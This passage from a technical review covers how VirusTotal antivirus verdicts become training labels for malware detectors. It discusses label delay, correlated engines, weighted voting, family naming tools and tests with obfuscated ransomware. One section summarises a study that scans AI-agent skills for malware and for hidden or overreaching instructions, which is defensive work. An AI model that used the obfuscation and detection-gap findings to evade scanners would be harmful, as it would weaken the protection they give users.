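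LAMDA's comparison covers only apps that already had at least four detections, so it can't show how many apps labelled benign have since turned out to be malicious, which is the error that waiting is supposed to correct. Also, an unchanged count may mean that nobody has rescanned the app, which could explain why two-thirds of the apps from 2022 had the same count as before, compared with 8% of those from 2013.

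### Why the scan date matters in a chronological split

Researchers often test a detector with a chronological split, in which every training file is older than every test file. This imitates real use, where a detector has to judge files that appeared after its training. But if the researchers scan the whole collection on one day, the test files get their labels sooner after first appearing than the training files do.

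Researchers might collect files first submitted from January to December, rescan them all on 31 December, train a detector on those from January to September and test it on the rest. Every training file is then scanned at least 92 days after its first submission, and every test file at most 91 days after. For test files from December, the gap is at most 30 days, and some of the malware among them will be labelled benign because vendors do not detect it yet. As with the newest apps in Transcendent, the detector's score may therefore change from October to December even if its real performance does not.

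Researchers can fix this in two ways. They can rescan each file when it reaches a fixed age, say 90 days, so that every label has the same time to mature. Or they can wait until the newest file reaches that age and then rescan everything. The second way is simpler and guarantees a minimum age, but the labels on older files will have had longer to mature. Either way, researchers must request the rescans themselves, because waiting alone does not update a stored report.

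Mature labels create a different problem in the training set. A detector trained on 1 October can learn only from labels that exist by that date. The label for a January file can have had nine months to mature, but the label for a late September file can have had a few days at most. If researchers train the detector on labels from a scan the following summer, it benefits from information that nobody had when it would have gone into use.

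Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, call the remedy temporal label consistency, which means that the training labels, as well as the training files, must be older than the test files. In their experiments, breaking this rule raised the measured detection rate by almost 20 percentage points. A realistic test therefore needs the report available on the training date for each training file and a late report for each test file.

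### What a short wait does to the benign class

Miller and colleagues cite a study in which antivirus products detected 66% of malware within 24 hours, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. At the 66% rate, a collection of 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign files would still have 340 undetected malicious files after one day. If every undetected file is labelled benign and the engines raise no false alarms, 340 of the 1,340 files labelled benign, or 25%, would really be malware.

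| Scan after | Malware detected | Malware labelled benign | All files labelled benign | Share of these that is malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 660 | 340 | 1,340 | 25% |
| 1 week | 720 | 280 | 1,280 | 22% |
| 1 month | 930 | 70 | 1,070 | 6.5% |

In this example, waiting a month removes four-fifths of the wrong labels, but a week hardly helps. The malicious class never contains errors, but it is incomplete. After one day it lacks the 340 files that are hardest for engines to recognise, which makes it an easier test for a detector.

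The share depends on the mix of files. With 10,000 benign files instead of 1,000, the same 340 undetected files make up only 3.3% of the benign class after a day, and the 70 still undetected after a month make up 0.7%.

These detection figures are probably too pessimistic for a label based on about 70 engines. Miller and colleagues quote them without a threshold. If the figures describe a typical single product, a rule that needs only one or two detections would miss much less malware. The daily scans by Zhu and colleagues allow a rough check. At *t* = 2, 7,006 files were malicious throughout and 442 changed their label at least once. Even if all 442 were malware that the engines recognised late, they would be only 6% of the malware in the collection, far below the 34% in the example. The two sets of files also differ. Many uploads to VirusTotal are new variants of known malware, which existing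 signatures match. Engines would miss more files on the first day in a collection of more original malware.

### Choosing a waiting period

The waits that researchers have used or proposed range from weeks to more than a year. According to Zhu and colleagues, an earlier study by Kantchelian and colleagues assumed that labels become stable four weeks after submission, which is the shortest wait considered here. EMBER2024's makers require 30 days to pass before they accept a benign label, and they look at each report again after at least 90 days. Miller and colleagues used labels from scans at least eight months after a file first appeared, in place of human experts' judgement. Zhu and colleagues kept scanning for roughly a year, though they don't propose waiting that long. They conclude that the benefit of following labels for months is "quite limited".

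That conclusion seems to conflict with the practice of waiting before labelling files. How long to wait depends on whether the aim is a stable verdict from each engine, a stable threshold label, or a correct label.

For individual engines, Zhu and colleagues are right that waiting does little. After day 50, only 9.4% of the files had no further verdict changes from any of the 65 engines during the study, and that share barely rose for months. With only the five engines that changed their verdicts least, 88% of files were stable from the first day and 95% by day 77. But one of those five, Avast-Mobile, was stable only because it never flagged any of the 14,423 files, so a researcher who selects engines for stability alone may choose useless ones.

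For threshold labels, the effect of waiting depends on *t*. At *t* = 2, only 442 files ever changed label, so a later scan could correct at most 442 labels. If all of these files were malware first labelled benign, they would make up 6% of the benign class on the first day. They are a small share of the collection, but 6% of the benign class would be a large error for a researcher who wants to measure a false positive rate of 1%. At *t* = 40, 30.2% of labels changed, so the scan date matters much more.

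A stable label can still be wrong, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. When they tested the engines on a small set of known ransomware, the engines were more accurate after about three months than on the first day. This is a reason to wait, even though individual verdicts never settle.

In the feed recorded by van Liebergen and colleagues, half of the late detections appeared within 7 days, and the mean delay was 23.8 days. At most about 26% can have taken 90 days or more, because a larger share would by itself have pushed the mean above 23.8. By the same reasoning, at most 10% can have taken eight months or longer. The true shares may be much smaller. However, these limits don't account for detections that came after the recording ended, and files that first appeared late in the year had little time to show a slow detection.

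For a low threshold, 30 days followed by a forced rescan therefore looks like a reasonable minimum. That is long enough for most of the late detection in the feed, in the figures that Miller and colleagues cite and in the average that Haq and colleagues measured. Waiting 90 days gives some protection against the minority of files that take longer, with little drawback unless the researcher needs very recent files. The evidence for waiting eight months or a year is weaker. Some labels will improve, but engines will also leave VirusTotal, join it and drop old detections in the meantime, and none of these studies separates those effects. A researcher who insists on 40 detections has more reason to wait longer, though lowering the threshold would stabilise the labels more than waiting would.

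Kantchelian and colleagues assumed that labels would be stable after four weeks, but the daily scans contradict this for individual engines. EMBER2024 uses nearly the same wait, 30 days. Its rule requires only that most malware has at least one detection by then, which is a much weaker condition than stable labels.

### Malware that no engine ever detects

All of these estimates use the engines' later verdicts as the ground truth for the earlier ones. If no engine ever flags a malicious file, the file is labelled benign no matter how long the wait, and the statistics count that wrong label as stable.

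Van Liebergen and colleagues looked for such files by grouping the feed by structural hash, a short code that VirusTotal computes from features such as a program's size, sections and imported functions. Files with the same code are usually close relatives. In 29,000 groups, several engines detected most of the files, but 190,000 files in these groups had no detections. Those files are probably malicious, although a shared structure is not proof. The method can find only undetected relatives of known malware.

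Suppose that, in the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 supposedly benign files are malware that no engine will ever detect. The benign class is then 29% malicious after a day instead of 25%, and 11% after a month instead of 6.5%. The malicious share never falls below 5%, however long the researchers wait. The collection contains 1,050 malicious files, so the engines have found 89% of them after a month, not 93%. A researcher who has only the scan reports would see the number of late detections fall to zero and could easily conclude that the labels were now correct.

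## Agreement between engines and methods for weighting their votes

A count threshold gives every engine one vote, which is reasonable if the engines reach their verdicts independently. But some antivirus products run the same detection technology under different names, so five detections from them may reflect a single decision. Zhu and colleagues used their daily scans to find which engines give the same verdicts.

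### Engines with nearly identical verdicts

To compare two engines' daily verdicts on a file, Zhu and colleagues needed a measure that accounts for timing. If one engine raises a one-day alarm on day 2 and another does so on day 3, both vendors may have had the same information. That is less likely if the second engine's alarm comes on day 10.

The researchers divided each engine's daily verdicts on a file into weeks and recorded four numbers for each week: the flips to malicious, the flips back, the longest run of malicious verdicts and the longest run of non-detections. The numbers for all weeks form a vector. The similarity of two engines on that file is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

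Over two weeks, an alarm on day 2 gives the vector (1, 1, 1, 5, 0, 0, 0, 7), and an alarm on day 10 gives (0, 0, 0, 7, 1, 1, 1, 4). Their similarity is

63 / √(77 × 68) = 0.871.

For alarms on days 2 and 3, it is 0.995.

The researchers averaged the similarity over all files for each pair of engines. They then merged the most similar engines into clusters, stopping when the distance between clusters (1 minus the similarity) reached 0.01. This produced five clusters covering 16 of the 65 engines.

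| Engines in the cluster | Known connection |
|---|---|
| BitDefender, GData, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft, MicroWorld-eScan, ESET-NOD32 | BitDefender's technology, apparently in all but ESET-NOD32 |
| Microsoft, McAfee, McAfee-GW-Edition, Cyren | one company makes both McAfee products |
| Kaspersky, ZoneAlarm | ZoneAlarm used Kaspersky's engine |
| Avast, AVG | the companies merged in 2016 |
| K7AntiVirus, K7GW | same company |

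In the cluster of six, pairs of engines had a similarity above 0.99 on an average of 14,147 files, or 98% of the collection. In the cluster of four, the average was 97%. The other 49 engines joined no cluster at this limit. When the researchers relaxed the limit to 0.2, 28 engines formed one large cluster and 37 still belonged to no cluster.

Engines can have highly similar results without depending on each other. Two excellent, independent engines would agree on almost every file because both would be right. About half of the files had no detections on the first day, so even mediocre engines agree on many of them by not flagging them. For labelling, it matters most whether engines make the same mistakes.

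Shared glitches are better evidence of a common source, because separate engines are unlikely to flip on the same days. Zhu and colleagues show one file on which five of the six engines in the largest cluster, all but ESET-NOD32, flipped at the same times throughout the year. The same five clustered again, without ESET-NOD32, in the shorter test on Android apps. They therefore appear to use the same technology, while ESET-NOD32 may be a separate engine that usually gives the same labels.

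### Engines that follow others

Some engines tend to change their verdicts shortly after others do. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues adapted a model from research on social networks. Suppose engine A flips to malicious 100 times across all files, and in 30 of those cases engine B makes the same flip on the same file within seven days. A's "active influence" on B is then 0.30. The researchers calculated this for every pair of engines, separately for flips to malicious and flips back.

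They also calculated a "passive influence", which is the number of times B flips to a verdict that A has already held for seven days, divided by the number of seven-day stretches in which A held that verdict. Passive influence was weak in general, though stronger for flips to malicious than for flips back.

AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit each followed many other engines, but not always the same ones. Of these four, only AegisLab strongly followed Microsoft, and only Comodo strongly followed Cylance and Qihoo-360. No engine strongly influenced all the others. Ikarus had the most active influence on flips from benign to malicious.

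Zhu and colleagues warn that an engine may change its verdicts after another engine does without copying it. Vendors may use the same outside source, such as a blacklist, and some may take longer to act on it. If a blacklist adds a file on Monday, one vendor may release a detection on Tuesday and another on Friday. The second engine will seem to follow the first, even if neither vendor has looked at the other's verdicts.

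The score also doesn't account for how often the follower usually flips. AegisLab and F-Secure change their verdicts so often that they will sometimes flip soon after another engine by chance. A fairer score would compare how often B flips in the week after A flips with how often B flips in an ordinary week.

The four engines that had followed others on Windows programs influenced them on Android apps, which does not fit the idea that certain vendors always copy. Proving copying requires an experiment. In Kaspersky's test, for example, the company planted false detections of harmless files and checked which competitors repeated them.

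### Licences, mergers and shared data

Most of the close agreement has commercial causes. Joyce, Raff and colleagues mapped the publicly known links between antivirus products in *MalDICT*. They looked for products whose detection names have a similar format, then checked each suspected link against public information. Eleven products in their data use BitDefender's engine to varying degrees, often alongside their own technology. ALYac and Qihoo 360 each use several outside engines.

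Companies also buy one another. Commtouch, for example, acquired F-Prot and changed its own name to Cyren. Mergers can affect scan results, as Botacin's *On the uniqueness of AntiVirus labels* showed with detection names from 72 engines between 2006 and 2020. A classifier trained on AVG's names from 2006 at first attributed about 10% of Avast's names to AVG, rising to about 50% in 2016, when the two companies combined their engines. A classifier trained on AVG's names up to 2016 attributed all of Avast's names from then on to AVG.

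Separate companies can also learn from the same data. Krisiloff points out in *Measure Twice, Quarantine Once* that VirusTotal's public detections create a feedback loop in which scanners can learn from one another. But Joyce and colleagues write in *MalDICT* that known links between engines do not explain all of the correlation, and that the remaining causes are poorly understood.

### How many separate votes a scan report contains

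If six engines share a faulty signature that matches a harmless installer, all six will flag it. That single mistake is enough to label the installer malicious at a threshold of *t* = 5.

Engines that make the same mistakes can greatly increase the number of harmless files labelled as malware. Suppose a file is labelled as malware when at least five of 65 engines flag it, and each engine wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. If the engines make their mistakes independently, about 1 harmless file in 2,000 will be mislabelled. If six of the engines always make the same mistakes, those six alone will cause 1 harmless file in 100 to be mislabelled, about 20 times as many.

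EMBER2024 requires five unrelated engines to flag a file as malicious, but this rule avoids counting related engines separately only if the dataset's makers know they are related. If all ten engines in the two largest clusters flagged a file, a rule based on publicly known links would probably count five separate votes: BitDefender's technology, ESET, Microsoft, McAfee and Cyren. That would be just enough to label the file malicious, although the daily scans show that these engines rarely disagree.

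Zhu and colleagues recommend treating the verdicts of closely correlated engines as "redundant votes" and giving them less weight. One simple way to do this is to divide one vote equally among the engines in a cluster. Each of the five engines that appear to share BitDefender's technology would then add 0.2 to the detection count.

A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra engines. Suppose *n* engines have verdicts with the same variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation *r*. The variance of their average verdict is

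σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

With *k* independent engines, the variance would be σ²/*k*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of votes:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 65 engines and *r* = 0.2, this is 65/13.8, or about 4.7. The value of 0.2 is illustrative, because Zhu and colleagues did not report such a correlation. The correlation *r* should be measured across files that are all harmless or all malicious. Otherwise, engines would count as correlated simply because they all detect malware and leave harmless files alone.

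| Correlation *r* | 10 engines | 65 engines | Any number of engines, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 15.5 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At *r* = 0.2, going from 10 engines to 65 adds the equivalent of only about one independent vote. The equivalent number of independent votes can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 5, however many engines are used.

The formula assumes that every pair of engines has the same correlation, but real engines form clusters. If six of 65 engines always agree and the other 59 are independent, the average correlation over all pairs is only 0.007, and the formula gives about 44 effective votes. That number is a fair measure of how reliable the average verdict is, but a mistake shared by all six linked engines still passes *t* = 5. A researcher who uses a low threshold therefore needs to know which engines are linked, which the average correlation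 doesn't show.

### Weighting engines by their error rates

A detection by an engine that almost never raises false alarms is much stronger evidence than one by an engine that flags every packed file. If the engines' error rates are known, probability theory gives the appropriate weights for their votes.

Let *dᵢ* be the detection rate of engine *i* and *fᵢ* its false positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a file is malicious, given all the verdicts, are the odds before the scan multiplied by one factor for each engine:

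P(*vᵢ* | malicious) / P(*vᵢ* | benign).

This factor is *dᵢ*/*fᵢ* if the engine flags the file and (1 − *dᵢ*)/(1 − *fᵢ*) if it does not. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the engines' verdicts are independent given whether the file is malicious. For example, one engine's mistake on a harmless file must not make another's more likely. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each engine adds the logarithm of its factor to the file's score.

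| Engine | Detection rate | False positive rate | Points if it flags the file | Points if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.50 | ln(0.10/0.99) = −2.29 |
| B | 50% | 5% | ln(0.50/0.05) = 2.30 | ln(0.50/0.95) = −0.64 |

Engine A misses only a tenth of malware, so its failure to flag a file is substantial evidence that the file is harmless. Engine B misses half, so its failure to flag a file is only weak evidence. A count threshold ignores this difference because it counts every non-detection as 0.

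Suppose a third engine, C, has the same error rates as B, and half of the files in the collection are malicious. If B and C flag a file and A does not, the score is 2.30 + 2.30 − 2.29 = 2.31, which gives odds of about 10 to 1 that the file is malicious. If only A flags it, the score is 4.50 − 0.64 − 0.64 = 3.22 and the odds are about 25 to 1, so a file flagged only by A is more likely to be malicious than one flagged only by B and C.

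The probability that a flagged file is malware also depends on the proportion of malicious files in the dataset. If one file in ten is malicious, the starting odds are 1 to 9 and the score starts at −2.20. The probability of malware is then about 53% for the file that B and C flag, and about 73% for the file that only A flags.

This method is a weighted vote of the kind described earlier, with the weights derived from error rates. An engine's weight is the difference between its two scores, which is 6.79 for A and 2.94 each for B and C. When half of the files are malicious, the cut-off for these three engines is 3.58. A's weight exceeds that on its own, but without A, both B and C have to flag the file.

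Related engines distort the result even more here than under a count threshold. If six products run the same technology and have B's error rates, a detection by all six adds 13.8 points, which multiplies the odds by a million. The six detections are only as informative as one, so they should multiply the odds by ten. A false alarm from the shared technology would therefore produce a wrong label with almost complete confidence.

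### Estimating error rates without reference labels

To measure an engine's error rates directly, a researcher needs reference labels, which come from a source other than the engines' votes, such as expert analysis. Dawid–Skene models, named after two statisticians who published the method in 1979, avoid this requirement. They treat each file's true nature as unknown and estimate it together with the error rates. The usual procedure is called expectation maximisation:

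1. Give each file a provisional probability of being malicious, for example the share of engines that flag it.
2. Estimate each engine's detection rate and false positive rate as if these probabilities were correct.
3. Use the estimated rates to recalculate each file's probability, as in the weighted vote above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

It may seem odd that this can work without a single correct answer to learn from. The information comes from how often the engines agree. Suppose that three independent engines are right with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, and that each is equally accurate on malicious and harmless files. Let *aᵢ* = 2*pᵢ* − 1, which is 0 for an engine that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Two engines agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate at which engines *i* and *j* agree, minus the rate at which they disagree, is

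*cᵢⱼ* = *aᵢaⱼ*.

A researcher can measure all three values of *c* from scan reports and solve for the accuracies. For the first engine,

*a*₁² = *c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃.

If engines 1 and 2 agree on 74% of files, engines 1 and 3 on 66%, and engines 2 and 3 on 62%, then the values of *c* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives *a*₁ = 0.8, so engine 1 is right 90% of the time. It also gives accuracies of 80% for engine 2 and 70% for engine 3. The only further assumption is that the engines do better than guessing, because engines that were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree equally often.

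This reasoning fails when engines share errors. Suppose engine 1 is still right 90% of the time, while engines 2 and 3 run the same technology, always give the same verdict and are right 70% of the time. Then *c*₂₃ = 1, and *c*₁₂ and *c*₁₃ are both 0.32. The formula now gives an accuracy of 66% for engine 1 and 100% for engines 2 and 3. It overestimates the two identical engines because they always agree with each other, and underestimates the best engine because it often disagrees with them. More files won't correct these estimates, because the agreement rates in this example are already exact.

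Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues (2015), in *Better Malware Ground Truth*, applied a model of this type to VirusTotal verdicts from 34 engines on 279,327 programs that first appeared between January 2012 and June 2014. They trained the model by expectation maximisation and tested how well it predicted labels derived from later scans. The model was consistently more accurate than every rule of the form "at least *k* of *n* engines".

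They also used labelled files to train a logistic regression, which learns one weight per engine and adds up the weighted verdicts. With only 100 randomly chosen labelled files, it detected 80% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The best count threshold detected 60% at the same false positive rate.

Zhu and colleagues object that the model treats engines as independent, which contradicts the clusters of engines they found. They add that Kantchelian and colleagues did not control how often VirusTotal rescanned the files and had no real ground truth for the malware. In *AVCLASS*, Sebastián, Rivera and colleagues also criticise the independence assumption, because groups of engines copy a leader's detection names.

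The objection about independence applies most strongly to the version without labelled files, because that version depends entirely on agreement between engines. Logistic regression does not need independent engines. If two engines always give the same verdict, the regression can divide the weight between them, and the labelled files limit their combined influence.

The lack of ground truth affects both versions. Kantchelian and colleagues scored their methods against later verdicts from antivirus engines, so a mistake that the engines share and never correct would count as a right answer. The results are good evidence that weights help to predict the engines' eventual verdicts, but weaker evidence that weights help to determine whether a file is malicious. The gain from 60% to 80% could be smaller or larger if measured against labels from human analysts.

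### From detection names to family labels

Engines' detection names can also show which family a malicious file belongs to, but this is a harder problem than detection. Engines have only two verdicts to choose from, while they use thousands of family names and often have different names for the same family. *AVCLASS* describes AVClass, the tool whose tags were used to recheck EMBER, with an example of ten detection names for one file:

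1. AVClass removes duplicate names. Two vendors rarely produce exactly the same name unless one copies the other or they share an engine. Emsisoft's name for the file is "Gen:Adware.Solimba.1 (B)", which is BitDefender's name with "(B)" added, so only one of the two counts.
2. It cuts off endings that contain no family information and splits the remaining names into words.
3. It discards generic words such as "adware", "trojan" and "win32".
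4. It replaces aliases, which are different names for the same family. Here "solimba" becomes "firseria".
5. It counts how many engines use each name and drops names with only one vote. "Firseria" has five votes and "outbrowse" has two, so the label is "firseria".

AVClass learns generic words and aliases from data. It treats a word as generic if it appears in detection names for more than eight known families. It treats one name as an alias of another if, in a large collection, more than 94% of the files with the first name also have the second.

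Sebastián and colleagues tested AVClass on five datasets with known families. They scored it out of 100 by F1, which combines precision (whether each group contains files from only one family) and recall (whether each family's files end up in one group). Scores ranged from 62.3 to 93.9. The best was on Drebin, whose family labels also came from antivirus names, so that test was partly circular. The worst was on Malicia, largely because AVClass did not treat "smartfortress" as an alias of "winwebsec", a family that makes up 59% of the dataset. Adding this alias by hand raised the score by 18 points.

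F1 measures how well a tool groups files, not whether it gives each group the right family name. In *ClarAVy*, Joyce, Everett and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter test to AVClass and their own tool, ClarAVy, by checking whether each gave the correct family name or a known alias. They used two collections whose labels do not come from antivirus products. MOTIF has 3,095 Windows programs, with families taken from security analysts' published reports. Their selection from MalPedia has 9,847 files of various types from 2,755 families.

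ClarAVy uses 934 handwritten rules to interpret the malware names from 103 antivirus products. It combines matching names from related products into one vote, then weights the votes with a variant of Dawid–Skene. To label families, the model has to estimate how often each product mistakes one family for another. With 50,000 families and 103 products, the full tables would take more than a terabyte of memory. But most pairs of families never appear in the same scan report, so ClarAVy stores only the pairs that do.

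| Tool and voting method | Correct on MOTIF | Correct on MalPedia |
|---|---|---|
| AVClass, default lists | 51.4% | 43.8% |
| AVClass, lists updated from about 40 million reports | 54.1% | 44.1% |
| ClarAVy, most common name wins | 60.0% | 51.2% |
| ClarAVy, weighted votes | 64.2% | 56.9% |

ClarAVy's better handling of names and aliases added an average of 6.5 percentage points over the updated version of AVClass, and weighting the votes added another 4.9.

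Even the best tool gives the wrong name to more than a third of the files in MOTIF. No voting method could correct many of these errors, because no engine gives the correct family in 18.6% of MOTIF's scan reports. In another 11.5%, only one engine does. Some wrong names are also those of closely related families. Of the 168 MalPedia files that ClarAVy wrongly assigned to the Zeus family, 133 belong to families built from Zeus's source code.

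ClarAVy gives each label a confidence score, and the MOTIF labels with a score of at least 70% were about 90% accurate. A researcher could keep only the files with these labels, but Joyce and colleagues warn that they are likely to be less evasive malware that more engines recognise. This would make the dataset easier to classify, as a high detection threshold does.

### Scanners that look for different things

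The weighting methods all assume that the engines are meant to detect the same thing. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which this assumption fails. It examines 67,453 "skills" for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a particular task. Users of the agent software OpenClaw share skills through ClawHub, a public registry.

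The registry checks each skill with three scanners. VirusTotal looks for known malware in the files. A static analyser searches code and text for risky patterns, such as dangerous commands or exposed passwords. SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, partly relies on a language model to judge whether the instructions give the agent too much power or conceal what the skill does. Several of the researchers work for NVIDIA or the OpenClaw Foundation.

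VirusTotal flagged 7.7% of the skills, the static analyser 6.6% and SkillSpector 48.7%. Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total.

Koc and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*).

Here *pₒ* is the share of skills on which two scanners agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance if each flagged skills at random at its own observed rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. VirusTotal and the static analyser agree on 87.4% of skills, but they would agree on 86.7% by chance because both leave most skills unflagged, so kappa is only 0.054. Across the three pairs of scanners, kappa ranges from 0.045 to 0.082.

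The registry also gives each skill an overall verdict, which was malicious for 206 skills and suspicious for 25,504. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the malicious skills and SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. Of the suspicious skills, VirusTotal flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector flagged 75.3%. VirusTotal is therefore more useful for finding malware inside a skill, and SkillSpector for finding instructions that deserve a closer look.

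These percentages don't measure accuracy, because the overall verdict comes from a language model that is given the scanners' results. SkillSpector also uses a language model, so it and the verdict model may give more weight to the same kinds of evidence. The low kappa values are more reliable, because they compare the scanners with each other rather than with the overall verdict. They don't measure agreement among the antivirus engines, because the study reduces all of VirusTotal's engines to one result per skill.

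Koc and colleagues suggest combining the three scanners' results in a statistical model to produce cleaner labels. A basic Dawid–Skene model would be a poor choice because it assumes that each file has one hidden label, which every scanner estimates. For example, a benign skill might need broad access to copy a user's meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector may warn about the access, and VirusTotal may find no malware. Both results would be correct, but the model would have to count one as an error.

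## Tests on files whose true nature is known

Engines can agree on a wrong label for years. Salem and colleagues tracked a copy of K-9 Mail, an open-source email app, that one of their students had turned into ransomware. From February 2017 onwards, every engine on VirusTotal labelled it benign, even after new scans. The team also altered a calculator app to delete the user's contacts whenever a calculation comes to 50. K7GW was the first engine to flag it, in July 2019.

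The email app's verdicts do not change, so only comparing them with a reference label can reveal the error. The researchers know the correct labels because their own group made the apps. With enough such files, a researcher can calculate the detection rate and false positive rate of an engine or a labelling rule, as well as how often its results change.

Salem and colleagues suspect that vendors concentrate on malware found in app markets and give little attention to files that appear only on VirusTotal. If so, tests with home-made malware underestimate how well engines detect malware that infects real users.

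### Disguised ransomware and disguised harmless programs

For their accuracy tests, Zhu and colleagues again wanted files that were new to VirusTotal. They started with four known ransomware programs, each already detected by 49 to 56 of the 65 engines. They then altered these programs with two tools that make code hard to analyse without changing what it does. Software companies use such tools to protect their products from copying. Each tool produced 60 new ransomware files.

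The researchers chose ransomware because it encrypts files and shows a ransom note, which makes its damage easy to see. It is also a fairly even test, since the vendors of 57 of the 65 engines advertise ransomware detection.

They used the same tools to make 80 disguised files from two harmless programs, a sorting program of their own and a Windows text editor. They also compiled 156 harmless programs from open-source code and left them undisguised. They then had VirusTotal scan each file daily for 70 to 105 days in 2019.

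| Files | From first to last day | On the last day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 ransomware files, one tool | engines became more accurate | 75.4% of engines detected nearly all |
| 60 ransomware files, the other tool | engines became more accurate | 24.6% of engines detected nearly all |
| 80 disguised harmless files | little change | about 25% of engines flagged none, and about 25% flagged more than 70% |
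| 156 plain harmless files | little change | almost no false alarms |

Both ransomware sets come from the same four programs, so the disguise probably caused the gap between 75.4% and 24.6%. Even on the last day, between 20% and 50% of engines detected less than half of the ransomware.

Waiting about three months did not remove the false alarms, however. This result may overstate how long false alarms last on real software, because these programs had no users to complain to the vendors.

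There were so many false alarms that a plain threshold of five detections would label at least 60% of the disguised harmless files as malware. About 16 engines, a quarter of the total, each flagged more than 70% of these files, so those engines alone gave the average file at least 11 detections. Since they could give no file more than 16, at least 60% of the files must have had five or more.

AVG, McAfee, Microsoft, Sophos and Symantec detected most of the ransomware but also flagged most of the disguised harmless files, probably because they were reacting to the disguise. All five were among the nine engines that earlier papers had singled out as reputable. Kaspersky, Jiangmin and Zillya detected most of the ransomware with relatively few false alarms, and of these three only Kaspersky was among the nine.

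### The thresholds that balanced precision and recall

Zhu and colleagues tested count thresholds on all 120 ransomware files together with one set of harmless files at a time.

| Harmless files | All 65 engines | Nine engines with a good reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | *t* = 2 to 15 gives a good balance | *t* = 1 or 2 works best |
| Disguised | only *t* = 45 to 55 gives precision above 95% while detecting half of the ransomware | precision above 90% costs about half of the ransomware |

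The range from 2 to 15 is the study's best-known practical result, but the test behind it is easier than it looks because all of the malware is disguised and none of the harmless programs are. A rule that flagged every disguised file, regardless of what the file did, would get a perfect score. The lower end works because undisguised harmless programs hardly ever have two detections. The upper end depends on how many engines flag the disguised ransomware, for whatever reason.

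The result for disguised harmless files also depends on the ratio of harmless to malicious files. If a rule detects 60 of the 120 ransomware files with a precision of at least 95%, it can mislabel at most three of the 80 harmless ones, or 3.75%. With ten harmless files for every malicious one, the same error rates would give a precision of 57%.

Zhu and colleagues advise against a small threshold when the harmless files in a collection may be obfuscated, and suggest using only engines that handle obfuscation well. Their test provides little evidence about which engines those are, because all its obfuscated harmless files come from two programs.

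The zero-detection rule for benign files, as in EMBER2024, would keep most disguised harmless programs out of the benign class. In this test, any one of the 16 overcautious engines alone would exclude more than 70% of them. A detector trained on such a dataset could learn that disguise itself is a sign of malware, and the dataset's own test files would not reveal the mistake.

### The same vendor's engine on and off VirusTotal

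Thirty-six of the vendors on VirusTotal also offered a desktop product. Zhu and colleagues installed each product on its own virtual machine and scanned the four sets of files on four different days. They cut the internet connection during the scans so the products could not send the files to their vendors.

The desktop and VirusTotal versions of an engine disagreed on an average of 25.4% of one ransomware set, 29.2% of the other and 23.4% of the disguised harmless files. They never disagreed on the plain harmless files. For ZoneAlarm, Tencent and Qihoo-360, the two versions disagreed on more than 90% of one ransomware set, because the desktop versions reported none of the files that the VirusTotal versions detected.

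Of the 36 engines, 25 had a higher detection rate on VirusTotal than on the desktop, but 26 had lower precision. This fits VirusTotal's statement that vendors often use stronger heuristics on its service. When the researchers restored the internet connection, the overall gap between desktop and VirusTotal results narrowed but did not close, and 23 products gave the same results as before.

Salem and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction for an Android engine. In September 2019, VirusTotal was running a version of BitDefender that corresponded to a free edition for old versions of Windows. That version detected none of ten malicious apps they had picked at random from the AMD dataset, while BitDefender's own Android app detected seven. A missing detection can therefore reflect the version that VirusTotal runs, and good reviews of a product are weak evidence about its verdicts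 there.

### Thresholds on hand-labelled Android apps

The 200 Android apps that Salem and colleagues analysed by hand are a more natural test, because they come from the AndroZoo archive and not from the researchers' own tools. One set has 24 malicious and 76 benign apps. The other, all developed in 2019, has 10 malicious and 90 benign. The team compared thresholds on scan reports from 5 July to 8 November 2019.

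They scored each labelling rule with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Here TP and TN are the numbers of malicious and benign apps that the rule labels correctly, FP is the number of benign apps it labels malicious, and FN the number of malicious apps it labels benign. The score is 1 if every label is right and around 0 if the rule does no better than chance. It is more informative here than the share of correct labels, because a rule that called every app benign would be right on 90% of the newer apps.

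On the 2019 apps, thresholds of 3 and 4 gave more accurate labels than *t* = 1 or a 50% rule. The scores of fixed thresholds rose and fell within the four months, especially on these newer apps. Part of this movement could come from one or two apps, because so few of the apps are malicious. A rule that labels all 100 apps correctly scores 1, but a single missed malicious app would lower its score to 0.94, and a single false alarm would instead lower it to 0.95.

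Salem and colleagues also tested thresholds calibrated on older files. For each scan date, they found the threshold that best separated malicious AMD apps from benign Google Play apps in a large collection. These thresholds ranged from 10 to 13 detections and labelled the 2019 apps poorly. By September 2019, the malicious AMD apps averaged 26 detections, a count that new malware may take years to reach. A threshold that suits old malware can therefore be far too high for new malware, even when both are scanned on the same day.

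### How Maat learns a labelling rule

Maat, the system that Salem and colleagues built, replaces the fixed threshold with a rule learned from past scan reports:

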